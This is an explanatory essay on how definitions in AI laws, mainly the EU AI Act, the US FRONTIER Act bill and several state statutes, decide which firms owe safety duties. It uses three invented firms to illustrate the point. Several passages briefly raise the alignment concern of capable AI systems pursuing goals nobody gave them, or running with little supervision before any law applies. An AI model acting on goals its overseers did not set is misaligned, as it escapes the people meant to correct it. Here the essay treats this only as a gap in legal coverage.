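# How Legal Definitions of Artificial Intelligence Decide Who Bears Safety Duties

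## How a definition in a law decides who has a duty

A law on artificial intelligence usually defines its terms near the beginning, and those definitions apply even if they differ from everyday or scientific usage. Later sections use the defined terms to state duties. For example, a "provider" must keep records, and a "large frontier developer" must publish a safety plan. The definitions determine who has these duties and most of the law's scope, meaning the systems, models, firms and activities to which the law applies. A legislature can therefore create, remove or move a duty by editing a definition, without changing the sentence that states the duty.

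A law's definitions section can be long. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act has 68 numbered definitions and two more that an amendment inserted in 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Congress has not passed, has 22. Other definitions may matter more than that of "artificial intelligence", which is the subject of much of the public argument. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme of the Aspen Institute, published a handbook of legal AI definitions in which Nicholas Garcia observes that companion terms such as "developer", "deployer" and "high-risk system" often do more than the definition of AI to determine who has obligations.

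### A laboratory, a software company and a bank

Three invented firms will serve as examples. Alder is a laboratory that trains a large AI model. Brook is a software company that adapts Alder's model and sells a product for scoring loan applications. Cairn is a bank that buys Brook's product and uses it to decide who gets a mortgage.

Alder makes, roughly, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. A computer runs example data through the function, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the gap, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The legal texts closely match this description. The EU AI Act defines training data as data for fitting an AI system's "learnable parameters", and the FRONTIER Act bill describes a model weight as a numerical parameter that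 training adjusts and that helps determine how an input becomes an output.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Several laws use it as a rough stand-in for how capable the model is. The total depends on how a law defines it. The bill counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other substantial modification by the developer.

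Brook fine-tunes Alder's model. It continues training Alder's finished parameters on a smaller, specialised set of examples, such as old loan files, which changes the parameters and makes the model better at that one job. Brook could instead have used distillation, which means putting many questions to Alder's model and training a smaller model of its own on the answers. The smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability without Brook altering Alder's parameters. A rule for firms that alter someone else's parameters would therefore cover the fine-tuned model but not the distilled one.

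Alder's trained component is an AI model. Brook adds an interface, a database and some rules about when to refer a case to a human, and the whole product is an AI system. Under the EU AI Act, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model (one able to do a wide range of tasks), or has one developed. It then supplies the model or system, or puts the system into service, under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Alder is therefore the provider of a model, Brook is the provider of a system, and Cairn is a deployer.

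"Deploy" has a different meaning in the FRONTIER Act, a US bill. Under the bill, deploying a frontier model (the US term for the models trained with the most compute) means making it available to a third party. Alder therefore deploys the model under the bill, and the bank does not, even though the bank is the deployer in Europe.

### Five tests before anyone owes anything

Before any of these firms owes a duty, its case has to get through a sequence of questions:

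1. Does the thing count as AI under the law's definition?
2. Does it fall in a category that the law regulates, such as high-risk systems or frontier models?
3. Does this firm or person hold the role to which the duty belongs?
4. Has the act that starts the duty taken place, such as a sale or a release?
5. Does an exemption apply?

No statute lists the questions in this form, and a lawyer will start with whichever one looks most likely to rule out the duty. The order does not affect the result, because the duty exists only if the first four answers are yes and the fifth is no.

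Brook's loan-scoring product is an AI system under the EU AI Act because it infers a score from an applicant's data with little human involvement. It assesses the creditworthiness of individuals, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. Brook is the provider because it developed the product and sells it under its own name. The Act could still apply if Brook were based outside Europe, since the scope article, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers and deployers in other countries where the system's output is used in the Union. The sale to Cairn is a "placing on the market", the Act's term for first making a system available on the Union market. No exemption fits. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, Brook therefore owes a provider's duties. One is to demonstrate to a national authority, on a reasoned request, that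 the system meets the Act's requirements, according to the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

Small changes in the facts would change this result. If Brook had sold a fixed table of points per income bracket, written by hand, the product would very probably fail the first test. A product that only sorted the bank's incoming mail might be AI, but it would not be high-risk. Cairn fails the third test for the provider's duties, though it has its own duties as a deployer. The provider's duties also do not start while the finished product is on Brook's servers, has no customer and is not in use.

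The fifth test is harder to isolate because drafters often write exemptions into the definitions themselves. The EU definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before the developer places them on the market. Alder's prototype therefore doesn't legally count as a general-purpose AI model, so it needs no separate exemption. The FRONTIER Act bill similarly defines "deploy" to exclude giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Under that definition, Alder could give an unreleased model to outside safety testers without deploying it.

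Definitions also depend on one another, so changing one can change who has a duty. The bill requires a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that meets a financial threshold, to publish a safety framework. A frontier developer is a firm that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, which is a foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The bill takes its definition of "AI" from a 2020 statute.

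Failing a test ends the duty under that law only. A law against discrimination in lending binds Cairn whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or Alder's model turned the applicant down. Garcia uses this to argue that laws should sometimes not define AI at all, because discrimination, unsafe products and deception all predate the technology, and a law aimed at the harm does not go out of date when the technology changes. One of the handbook's examples is early US telecommunications law, which legislators wrote around voice calls on dedicated circuits and which fitted data networks badly. The argument seems strongest for familiar harms. It helps less when a law is meant to require a laboratory to test a model before any harm has occurred, since that law has to identify the model and the laboratory somehow.

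### Moving a duty by changing a term

The provider of a high-risk system must demonstrate, on request, that the system meets the requirements. Under the current law, the authority sends that request to Brook. If the legislature redefined "provider" as whoever trained the model inside the system, the wording of the duty would stay the same, but the authority would write to Alder, which has never seen a loan application and may not know that Brook's product exists. If "provider" meant whoever uses the system, the authority would write to Cairn, the bank, which knows its applicants well but doesn't know how Alder trained the model. So the definition also affects how well the provider can perform the duty, because the three firms know different things.

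Article 25 of the real Act contains a version of this. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party counts as the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name or trademark on the system. If Cairn relabelled Brook's product as its own, it would take on a provider's obligations without having written any of the code. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), which maps the Act's six main categories of actor, calls this kind of change "role transformation".

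Legislators also change definitions deliberately to relieve some people of duties. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition of "safety component", a term that helps decide whether AI inside a product such as a machine is high-risk. The old definition covered a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property, but did not explain "safety function". Under the new one, a component fulfils a safety function if it is meant to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. According to the amendment's preamble, AI meant solely for user assistance, convenience or better performance has no such function. A manufacturer whose AI only tunes a machine's energy use now has a much better case that it owes no high-risk duties, even though the redefinition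 did not change the duties themselves.

Under the new wording, the provider determines the intended purpose, largely through its own instructions, sales material and technical documents, so a firm has some influence over its own classification. The new wording also keeps the second half of the old definition, so a convenience feature whose malfunction could injure someone still appears to be a safety component, whatever its maker intended.

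Colorado's 2024 law regulated all "high-risk" AI systems. The law that replaced it in May 2026, SB 26-189, applies only to automated decision-making technology used for "consequential decisions" about people (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). The legislature also dropped the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Firms in Colorado therefore have lighter duties than they would have had under the 2024 law, but the new definition accounts for only part of the reduction.

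### Too broad, too narrow, too vague

Critics of a definition usually object to one of three faults. It may be over-inclusive, covering things that the law's purpose gives no reason to regulate, as when a definition of AI includes Cairn's ordinary spreadsheets. It may be under-inclusive, missing things that cause the harm the law is meant to prevent. Or it may lack legal certainty, so that a firm cannot tell in advance whether the law applies to it. The EU's legislators cited two of these faults as reasons for redefining "safety component". They said the old text lacked the clarity providers needed and could extend the high-risk class further than the risks justified.

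The first two faults can be judged only against a purpose, and the FRONTIER Act bill is unusual in stating the standard. It would let a Commerce Department official adjust its numerical thresholds so that the defined terms cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude others. The official could only raise the thresholds, so a regulation could narrow definitions that proved too broad, but Congress would have to widen any that proved too narrow.

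Congress can still expressly delegate definitions to an agency, as the bill would do for its thresholds and for the criteria of a "substantial modification". But in *Loper Bright* (2024), the US Supreme Court ended deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so Congress can no longer leave a term vague and rely on the agency's interpretation to prevail in court. The introduction to the Aspen Digital handbook goes too far when it concludes from this ruling that lawmakers can no longer leave definitions to agencies.

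A threshold in training compute or revenue is easy to check, but it can cover a harmless model and miss a dangerous one. A definition based on purpose or risk follows the danger more closely but leaves more room for dispute. Even careful drafting can leave a definition unclear. The bill's text of 22 July 2026 numbers its definitions from 1 to 22 but refers back to them by letter, so "frontier developer" depends on a "subsection (l)" that does not exist. The drafters presumably meant the twelfth definition.

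Under-inclusion is the more worrying fault for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend. The systems of most concern in alignment are highly capable, act with little supervision, and may run inside Alder for months before Brook can buy access to them. If a law's duties begin only with a sale, such a system fails the fourth test during those months, however dangerous it is.

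### The main instruments

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation, warns that mistaking voluntary commitments for binding rules gives people a false sense of safety. Mistaking a bill for a statute does the same. Five of the six instruments below are law.

California and New York each enacted a frontier AI law in late 2025, according to the Daily Herald. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a statute that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as modelled in large part on the other two, with annual independent audits added. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) regards the three as similar enough to form a de facto national standard. The similarity has a drawback, since a model that falls outside the definition in one state may well fall outside it in the others. Colorado's law instead addresses decisions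 about consumers, and a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The federal bill went to House committees when it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

| Instrument | Status | Term that opens it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law; in force since 1 August 2024, applying in stages; amended July 2026 | "AI system"; for a separate set of duties, "general-purpose AI model" |
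| California SB 53 | Law; signed late 2025 | "Foundation model", and within it "frontier model" |
| New York RAISE Act | Law; signed late 2025 | "Frontier model" |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; signed 6 July 2026; effective 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | "Frontier model" |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Law; signed 14 May 2026; due to take effect 1 January 2027 | "Automated decision-making technology" |
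| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Federal bill; introduced 23 July 2026 | "Foundation model", and within it "frontier model" |

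## "AI system": how the general definition was written and rewritten

Most general definitions of AI in current law derive from a single sentence in a non-binding recommendation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, adopted the recommendation in May 2019. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea further back, to a standard textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which describes AI in terms of agents that perceive an environment and act on it.

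The 2019 wording defined an AI system as a "machine-based system" able to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence "real or virtual environments", for "human-defined objectives". A second sentence described such systems as working with "varying levels of autonomy". The definition did not use the word "intelligence". Trincado Castán (2024), in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence*, takes the omission as a sign that the drafters knew how indeterminate the word is, and repeats a remark by the AI researcher Oliviero Stock that a hundred researchers would give a hundred different definitions of AI.

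### Three drafts in Brussels

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal's definition kept the OECD's human-defined objectives but replaced "machine-based system" with "software" and required the developer to have used at least one technique listed in Annex I. The annex covered machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches (such as expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists), and "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". The Commission also added "content" to the possible outputs, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Autonomy appeared only in a recital, a numbered paragraph of the preamble that guides interpretation but is not binding by itself.

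The annex seems to have been an attempt to narrow the OECD's definition, but its last group widened it, because almost all software uses some statistics, search or optimisation. Suppose an analyst at Cairn, the bank, fits a trend line to last year's loan defaults in a spreadsheet. Read literally, the 2021 text made the spreadsheet an AI system, because it is software that uses a statistical approach to produce a prediction for an objective the analyst chose.

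Businesses and trade groups, including Intel, IBM and DigitalEurope, told the Commission that the definition covered too much, while others, including the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thought it covered too little. Trincado Castán sorts the debate into a broad and a narrow camp. The broad camp argued that a simple program can wrong people as a neural network can, so the law should regulate how software is used, regardless of the technique behind it. Some wanted to rename the law a "Software Act". The narrow camp replied that learned models bring new problems, such as opacity, and that a wide definition would impose costs on small firms whose software does nothing new. Estimates of compliance costs ranged from about €5,000 to €400,000, though other researchers disputed them.

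In March 2022 a draft opinion from the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee proposed the narrowest definition, keeping only machine learning and optimisation. One research group had already objected to leaving out expert systems, which explain their answers so well that users may follow bad advice simply because the explanation sounds right. Another objection was that, however long the list of techniques, a developer could escape the law by switching to one that the annex did not mention.

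The Council, which represents the member states' governments, set out its position in a text dated 25 November 2022. It deleted the annex but wrote machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches into the article. It replaced "software" with "system", brought autonomy into the article, and dropped the requirement that humans define the objectives. It also introduced the verb that now matters most, requiring that an AI system "infers" how to achieve its objectives. The Council said it aimed to distinguish AI from "more classical software systems". According to Trincado Castán, the Council gave no reason for choosing "infers" in either the recitals or its explanatory documents.

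Two new recitals kept the statistical and optimisation methods by placing logistic regression, Bayesian estimation, search and optimisation under the two remaining headings, so the definition still risked covering basic software. Trincado Castán reads the text more narrowly, arguing that these methods counted only when a developer used them to build a machine-learning or logic-based system. Another recital excluded systems using "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". This would have ruled out Brook's hand-written table of points for loan applicants, because people write every rule in it and the computer only applies them.

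Parliament took the opposite approach in the position it adopted on 14 June 2023. It removed every reference to techniques from the article and adopted most of the OECD's 2019 wording. It explained in an amended recital that alignment with international organisations would bring legal certainty, harmonisation and wide acceptance. The text no longer favoured one technology over another, but the article now contained very little to distinguish AI from ordinary programs. Parliament named "learning, reasoning or modelling capabilities" as the key characteristics of AI, but only in the recital. The article relied on "autonomy" to make the distinction, a term about as hard to define as "intelligence".

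Parliament departed from the OECD definition on one point that bears on alignment by allowing objectives to be "explicit or implicit" and no longer requiring that humans define them. Trincado Castán reports that some critics thought this invited science fiction about machines with aims of their own. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment research group at Berkeley, had offered a more ordinary interpretation, using a self-driving car as an example. The passenger's instruction to go from A to B is the explicit objective, and the implicit objectives are to avoid hitting pedestrians and to obey traffic laws on the way.

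### The OECD's revision and the final Article 3(1)

The OECD revised its definition of an AI system on 8 November 2023, while the EU institutions were negotiating. It did so to keep the text technically accurate, partly because of generative AI, according to the background to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. Some writers date the new definition to 2024 because the OECD revised other parts of the Recommendation in May of that year. The EU negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023 and used most of the OECD's new wording in Article 3(1).

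The OECD took several phrases from the EU's drafts, and the EU then copied them back from the OECD, which Sun and colleagues call a feedback loop. "Content" had been in the Commission's proposal from the start, "infers" came from the Council, and "explicit or implicit objectives" came from Parliament. The table compares the two OECD versions with the EU's final text and the US statute of 2020.

| Element | OECD 2019 | US statute 2020 | OECD 2023 | EU Article 3(1) |
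|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | Same | Same | Same |
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" |
| Operation | Can "make" outputs | Can "make" outputs; also perceives, builds models and uses "model inference" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | As OECD 2023 |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | As OECD 2019 | Adds "content" | As OECD 2023 |
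| Surroundings | "real or virtual" | "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | "physical or virtual" |
| Autonomy | In a separate sentence | Absent | In a separate sentence | Part of the test |
| Adaptiveness | Absent | Absent | In a separate sentence | Part of the test, but optional |

Alignment researchers worry about systems that pursue goals nobody gave them, but the 2019 definition's reference to human-defined objectives is probably a less serious gap than it looks. Under that wording, a system only has to be *able* to produce outputs for human-defined objectives, and a model that usually does what its users ask meets that requirement. Still, a developer's lawyer could use the wording to argue that a system falls outside the definition. The newer wording removes that argument. As Trincado Castán relates it, the OECD's explanation of "implicit" extends to systems that learn new objectives.

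The new verb, "infer", has had a worse reception. In the Aspen Digital handbook, which covers this family of definitions in entries by Custis, Walker and colleagues, the machine-learning researcher Margaret Mitchell calls the phrasing "stunningly unclear". Outside machine learning, "infer" means to reason, so readers may think of the system as a mind. Mitchell also argues that the phrasing misses systems long called AI, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, but covers a traditional weather forecast that runs on physics equations. The OECD takes a different view of Deep Blue in an explanatory post, arguing that engineers gave it the rules of chess, which let it play legal moves, but that its good moves came largely from reasoning about how the game might continue. The Commission also had to interpret "infer" in its 2025 guidelines, including whether it covers logistic regression.

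Several of the other phrases exclude almost nothing. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 article in the Wayne Law Review, the legal scholar Paul Weitzel points out that nearly anything is "content", and that every working machine influences a physical or virtual environment. "Recommendations" covers both a parole assessment and a list of suggested films. Weitzel allows that "predictions" narrows the definition a little.

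The last two rows of the table show where the EU departed from the OECD definition. The OECD's remark that AI systems differ in their autonomy is a description that excludes no system. Article 3(1) makes autonomy a condition, so a program with none is outside the Act, although the text sets no minimum level. Adaptiveness is optional, since the Act says only that a system "may exhibit" it. The definition therefore still covers models whose parameters never change after release, which include many deployed models.

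### Which laws use which version

The US Congress copied the first sentence of the OECD's 2019 definition into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It replaced the second sentence, on autonomy, with three operations: an AI system perceives environments, abstracts its perceptions into models, and uses those models to formulate options for information or action. The Act's definition is now at 15 U.S.C. 9401. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI adopted it, as did several later orders by Biden and Trump.

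The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill about the most capable models, still takes its definition of "AI" from this statute. The statute's wording predates ChatGPT, refers to human-defined objectives and does not mention generated content. This probably matters less than it seems to. Nathan Walker, another contributor to Custis and colleagues, argues that the statute can cover generative models because prediction underlies generation. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, and predictions are among the outputs the statute lists. Walker nonetheless wants Congress to add generation, autonomy and adaptivity to the text, because a court might interpret the omissions differently.

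Federal law also contains an older definition. In a 2018 defence act, Congress gave five alternative descriptions of AI, ranging from systems that learn from data to systems "designed to think or act like a human". *Defining Technologies of our Time*, an Aspen Digital handbook (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), describes this as the first legal definition of AI to come before Congress. A 2022 federal AI statute and a 2025 White House budget office memorandum still refer to it. So the term "artificial intelligence" may have different meanings in two federal programmes.

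The 2023 version has spread further. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, used identical wording in the December 2023 draft of its AI convention and kept the substance in the treaty it opened for signature in 2024. Colorado's 2024 law followed the definition closely but left out the sentence on autonomy. California's SB 53 also uses "explicit or implicit objectives" and "infer", but widens "machine-based system" to "engineered or machine-based system". Custis and colleagues list the EU Act as using the 2019 version, which is partly true of the Commission's proposal but not of the enacted text.

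These legislatures all used the definition for something other than its original purpose. The OECD's explanatory memorandum (OECD, 2024) describes the goal as stating what counts as an AI system "for purposes of the recommendation". A recommendation isn't legally binding, so a vague boundary does little harm there. In a statute with fines, a firm near the boundary has to pay a lawyer to find out whether the definition covers it.

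### Countries that chose other wording

China has regulated AI by type of service. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public and define only "generative artificial intelligence technology", meaning models and related technologies that can generate text, pictures, audio, video and similar content. This definition is narrow, but its boundary is unclear. Trincado Castán asks whether a spreadsheet that draws charts is a "relevant technology" that generates pictures, but concludes from the rest of the measures, including their rules on training data and labelling, that the drafters had machine learning in mind. The important limit for alignment is that the measures cover only services offered to the public, so they don't apply to a Chinese laboratory that keeps a model for its own researchers, however capable the model is.

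South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, defines "artificial intelligence" as the electronic realisation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning and judgement. It separately defines an "AI system" in terms close to the OECD's. Japan's 2025 act on promoting AI also compares the technology with human cognition and judgement. The Japanese law is mainly a policy framework and imposes few duties on companies, so the exact scope of its definition matters little.

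Brazil moved from a list of AI techniques to the OECD's wording, much as the EU did. The list was in the original version of its main AI bill, PL 2338. The version that the Senate approved in 2024 and sent to the lower house rephrases the OECD's 2023 text. *How VADER is your AI?* (Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Senate's version also uses "AI agents" to mean the developers, distributors and deployers of AI. In computer science an AI agent is software, so the term is likely to confuse the engineers who have to comply.

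The UK government's white paper on AI set out principles without attempting a complete definition. Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced a private member's bill in November 2023 that defined AI partly by processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities", but it lapsed at the 2024 general election. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a larger bill, lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. It named genetic algorithms, neural networks and machine learning, then added "or another technique", so the list barely limited the definition. Canada does have a binding directive on automated decisions by federal bodies. It avoids the term AI and covers any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision makers".

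The general definitions of AI described here vary, but all of them cover large language models. According to Trincado Castán, the debate over foundation models in the EU drafts was about which duties should apply to them, and nobody disputed that they were AI systems. That debate produced the Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI. Disputes over the general definition are mainly about whether it covers simpler systems, such as spreadsheets, scoring formulas and expert systems.

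### How well do the definitions work?

Weitzel collected one hundred documents from sixty-two countries and international bodies, broke each definition into its elements and counted how often each element appeared. A quarter of the jurisdictions use a definition that would treat a cheap calculator as AI, and about a third of the documents give no definition. Among those that do, autonomy or decision-making is the most common element (54 documents), followed by a machine or engineered basis and the word "system" (48 each), learning or adapting (46), and generating outputs (42). Thirty-six compare AI with human intelligence or abilities, thirty-one mention inference or reasoning, and seventeen name particular techniques.

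These figures show drafting habits well, but they do not measure the world's AI law. Weitzel gathered the documents from news reports, law-firm alerts, tracking services and similar sources, does not present the collection as comprehensive, and coded every definition alone and by hand. Weitzel searched for adopted texts, but the sample includes a Taiwanese draft and Canada's unpassed bill. The main example is a sundial in the abstract and a calculator in the introduction, and the two are not equivalent, since a calculator at least computes something from an input. Some of the percentages are of jurisdictions and others are of documents.

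Many of the thirty-two documents that don't define AI are declarations and strategies, such as the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which impose no duties and so don't need a precise definition. China's generative AI measures, which Weitzel also counts as lacking a definition, don't define AI itself but do define the technology they regulate.

Colorado's 2024 law gives some support to the claim about calculators. Its drafters combined an OECD-style definition with a list of technologies that were normally not high-risk, including calculators, spell-checkers and anti-virus software. They would not have needed to list calculators if they had trusted the definition to exclude them.

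Bezerra and colleagues, a group of researchers in Scotland and Brazil, tried something more systematic. Their framework, called VADER (for "validated as appropriately-defined for regulation"), tests a definition against six premises:

1. It is neutral between technologies and names none that may become obsolete.
2. Its technical terms are unambiguous.
3. It uses objective terms and avoids ideas such as cognition or consciousness.
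4. It excludes things from outside computing, such as a thermostat or the governor of a steam engine.
5. It excludes computing that is not AI, such as a business dashboard.
6. It includes all AI techniques.

A definition that fails premise 1, 4 or 5 is labeled "critical risk", meaning a risk of overregulation. One that passes those three but fails premise 2, 3 or 6 is labeled "revision needed". A definition must pass all six to be labeled "appropriate for regulation", and none of those tested did.

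| Definition | Premises failed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OECD 2019 | 4, 5, 6 | Critical risk |
| OECD 2023 | 4, 5 | Critical risk |
| EU AI Act | 6 | Revision needed |
| US Algorithmic Accountability Act (2023 bill) | 4, 5, 6 | Critical risk |
| UK private member's bill | 3, 4, 5 | Critical risk |
| Brazilian Senate bill | 2, 4, 5 | Critical risk |

The framework is most useful for its examples, because a drafter can check which phrases in a definition, if any, exclude a thermostat. The scores deserve less weight. Bezerra and colleagues judge both OECD versions technically unambiguous, including the one that Mitchell finds stunningly unclear. The EU Act scores better than the OECD text it follows only because of Recital 12, which mentions machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that enable inference. Bezerra and colleagues treat those two as a closed list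 that excludes other AI techniques, so the Act fails premise 6. Trincado Castán reads the same passage as illustrative, because it says the techniques "include" those two. On that reading the Act passes premise 6, but the recital also does less to exclude thermostats, which makes the passes on premises 4 and 5 doubtful.

For definitions like the OECD's, VADER recommends a list of techniques that are exclusive to AI. The EU began with a list, Annex I, and most of the trouble with it came from techniques that AI shares with ordinary statistics. A list without those techniques would have to be short and would need frequent amendment as researchers invented new methods, which is the problem premise 1 is supposed to prevent.

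### The case against defining AI at all

The term "AI" may itself be the reason so many attempts to define it have gone badly. In *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* (2023), Jonas Schuett argues that legislators should define the sources of the risks they want to reduce, instead of relying on the word "AI" to set a law's scope.

The argument starts from the standard that a definition fixing a law's scope should cover what the law's goal requires and little else. It should also be precise, understandable, practical to apply and flexible enough to accommodate technical change. Few people would dispute these requirements, but they conflict, because the more precisely a definition describes today's technology, the sooner it goes out of date.

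Schuett then argues that existing definitions of AI fail the most important of these requirements. Weitzel's survey and the VADER scores support this claim, but both test the general definition on its own, and many laws do not use it that way. As Trincado Castán observes, the EU's definition is based on the characteristics of the technology rather than on the Act's risks. The Act then sorts systems mainly by their intended purpose. Even if Cairn's trend-line spreadsheet counted as an AI system, the bank would owe high-risk duties for it only if it used the spreadsheet for a purpose that the Act lists. An over-inclusive definition does much more damage in a law where counting as AI is enough to create a duty.

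The next premise is that the sources of risk are easier to define than AI. Schuett names three kinds: technical approaches such as reinforcement learning, applications such as facial recognition, and capabilities such as physical interaction with the world. The premise is most convincing for applications, since a court can tell whether a bank uses a product to assess credit. It is less convincing for techniques, given the history of Annex I. Weitzel adds that a technique is a poor guide to how powerful a system is, because power also depends on data and computing resources, and "a brilliant architecture with limited data or compute would not be worth regulating". Capabilities come closest to what worries alignment researchers, but somebody has to test for them, and a developer may not know what a model can do until after training.

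Schuett therefore concludes that legislators should regulate the sources of risk directly and leave "AI" out of the provisions on scope. Garcia takes the milder view that laws should sometimes leave AI undefined, but that a definition is unavoidable in many contexts, as Adams and colleagues accept in their closing chapter.

The best argument for defining AI in a law whose duties depend on risk is that those duties are written for a certain kind of technology. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage the quality of their training data. If the Act covered every method of scoring loan applicants, that duty would apply to a clerk with a paper checklist, who has no training data to manage. A legislature could rewrite each duty to fit any method, but it would then be writing a law on lending, and it would need similar laws for hiring, policing and every other use on the high-risk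 list.

Leaving out the word also tends to move the boundary problem elsewhere. The US Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that members of Congress have introduced several times, regulates automated decision systems. The 2023 version covers "any system, software, or process" that uses computation as a basis for a decision or judgement, and excludes only "passive computing infrastructure". This is wider than any of the OECD texts, and a calculator seems to satisfy it whenever somebody bases a decision on the answer. The bill limits the effect by applying only to large companies, which moves the boundary into the definition of who is covered.

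Other laws can also refer to a shared definition. The Commission's 2022 proposal for a directive on AI liability took its definition of "AI system" from the AI Act. If each law had its own definition, a court might find that Brook's product was AI for safety duties but ordinary software when an injured customer sued. But any mistake in a shared definition spreads to every law that uses it.

The US frontier laws already do much of what Schuett recommends by setting thresholds in training compute. They also define AI, but the general definition hardly affects who owes duties under those laws, because ordinary software such as a spreadsheet isn't trained with 10^26 operations. If Congress replaced the 2019 wording in the FRONTIER Act bill with the 2023 wording, or with something looser than either, Alder would almost certainly owe the same duties.

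## Inference: where the law separates AI from ordinary software

The general definition of AI matters more in the EU AI Act than in the US frontier laws. High-risk duties don't apply to a scoring product that falls outside it, even if a bank uses the score to refuse mortgages. The European Commission counts seven elements in the definition, Article 3(1), and an ordinary payroll program meets most of them. It runs on a machine, and its objective is to pay people the right amount. Its output is arguably a decision, and it changes a virtual environment, the company's bank account. It doesn't adapt after release, but the definition makes adaptiveness optional.

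The autonomy requirement seems to add little to the inference test. Recital 12, which explains the definition, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026), a paper from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes two ways to read this. If autonomy means automation, the payroll program has it. If it means that people did not write all the rules behind the output, it is nearly the same as the inference test.

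The remaining requirement is that a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". When the Commission consulted on the definition in late 2024, it described autonomy, objectives and adaptiveness as "not decisive" for telling AI from other software, in a questionnaire that the bank trade association AFME (2024) answered that December. Many respondents also saw inference as the difficulty. *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025), written for the Commission by the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports that 142 respondents rated the need to clarify "infers" at ten out of ten, while 125 rated "machine-based system" at one out of ten.

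### What Recital 12 adds

Engineers use "inference" for running a trained model on new input, and statisticians use it for drawing conclusions about a population from a sample. The legal meaning differs from both. Recital 12 divides the capability to infer into two parts. The first is the process of obtaining outputs, which happens mostly while the system is in use. The second is a capability "to derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data", which is used mostly while the system is being built. Every program obtains outputs, so only the second part can separate AI from ordinary software. Whether Brook's loan-scoring product can infer therefore depends on whether a computer worked out the scoring formula from old loan files.

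The recital lists both machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that enable inference, but it also keeps the Council's exclusion of systems whose rules come only from people. The law-firm blog Data Protection Report points out that these passages conflict, because an expert system consists of rules that people wrote. One could reconcile them by arguing that an expert system chains its rules together to reach conclusions nobody wrote down, while a payroll program only carries out instructions. But that is a difference of degree, and the recital does not specify how much chaining is enough.

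### Four kinds of excluded system

The Act requires the Commission to issue guidance on the definition. The European Commission approved a draft on 6 February 2025 and formally adopted the text on 29 July. The result, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), does not bind anyone, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission accepts that some systems infer "in a narrow manner" and still places them outside the definition, because they have little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output. It describes four groups:

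- **Systems for improving mathematical optimisation**, such as a learned model that speeds up a physics-based weather simulation.
- **Basic data processing**, such as sorting a customer database, or a dashboard that charts sales without recommending anything.
- **Classical heuristics**, such as a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores each position with a formula its programmers wrote.
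- **Simple prediction**, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's.

The Commission's exclusion of the chess program is hard to reconcile with the OECD's reading of "infer", which covers Deep Blue, a program that worked roughly as the Commission's example describes. A few paragraphs before the exclusion, the Commission also lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques that enable inference.

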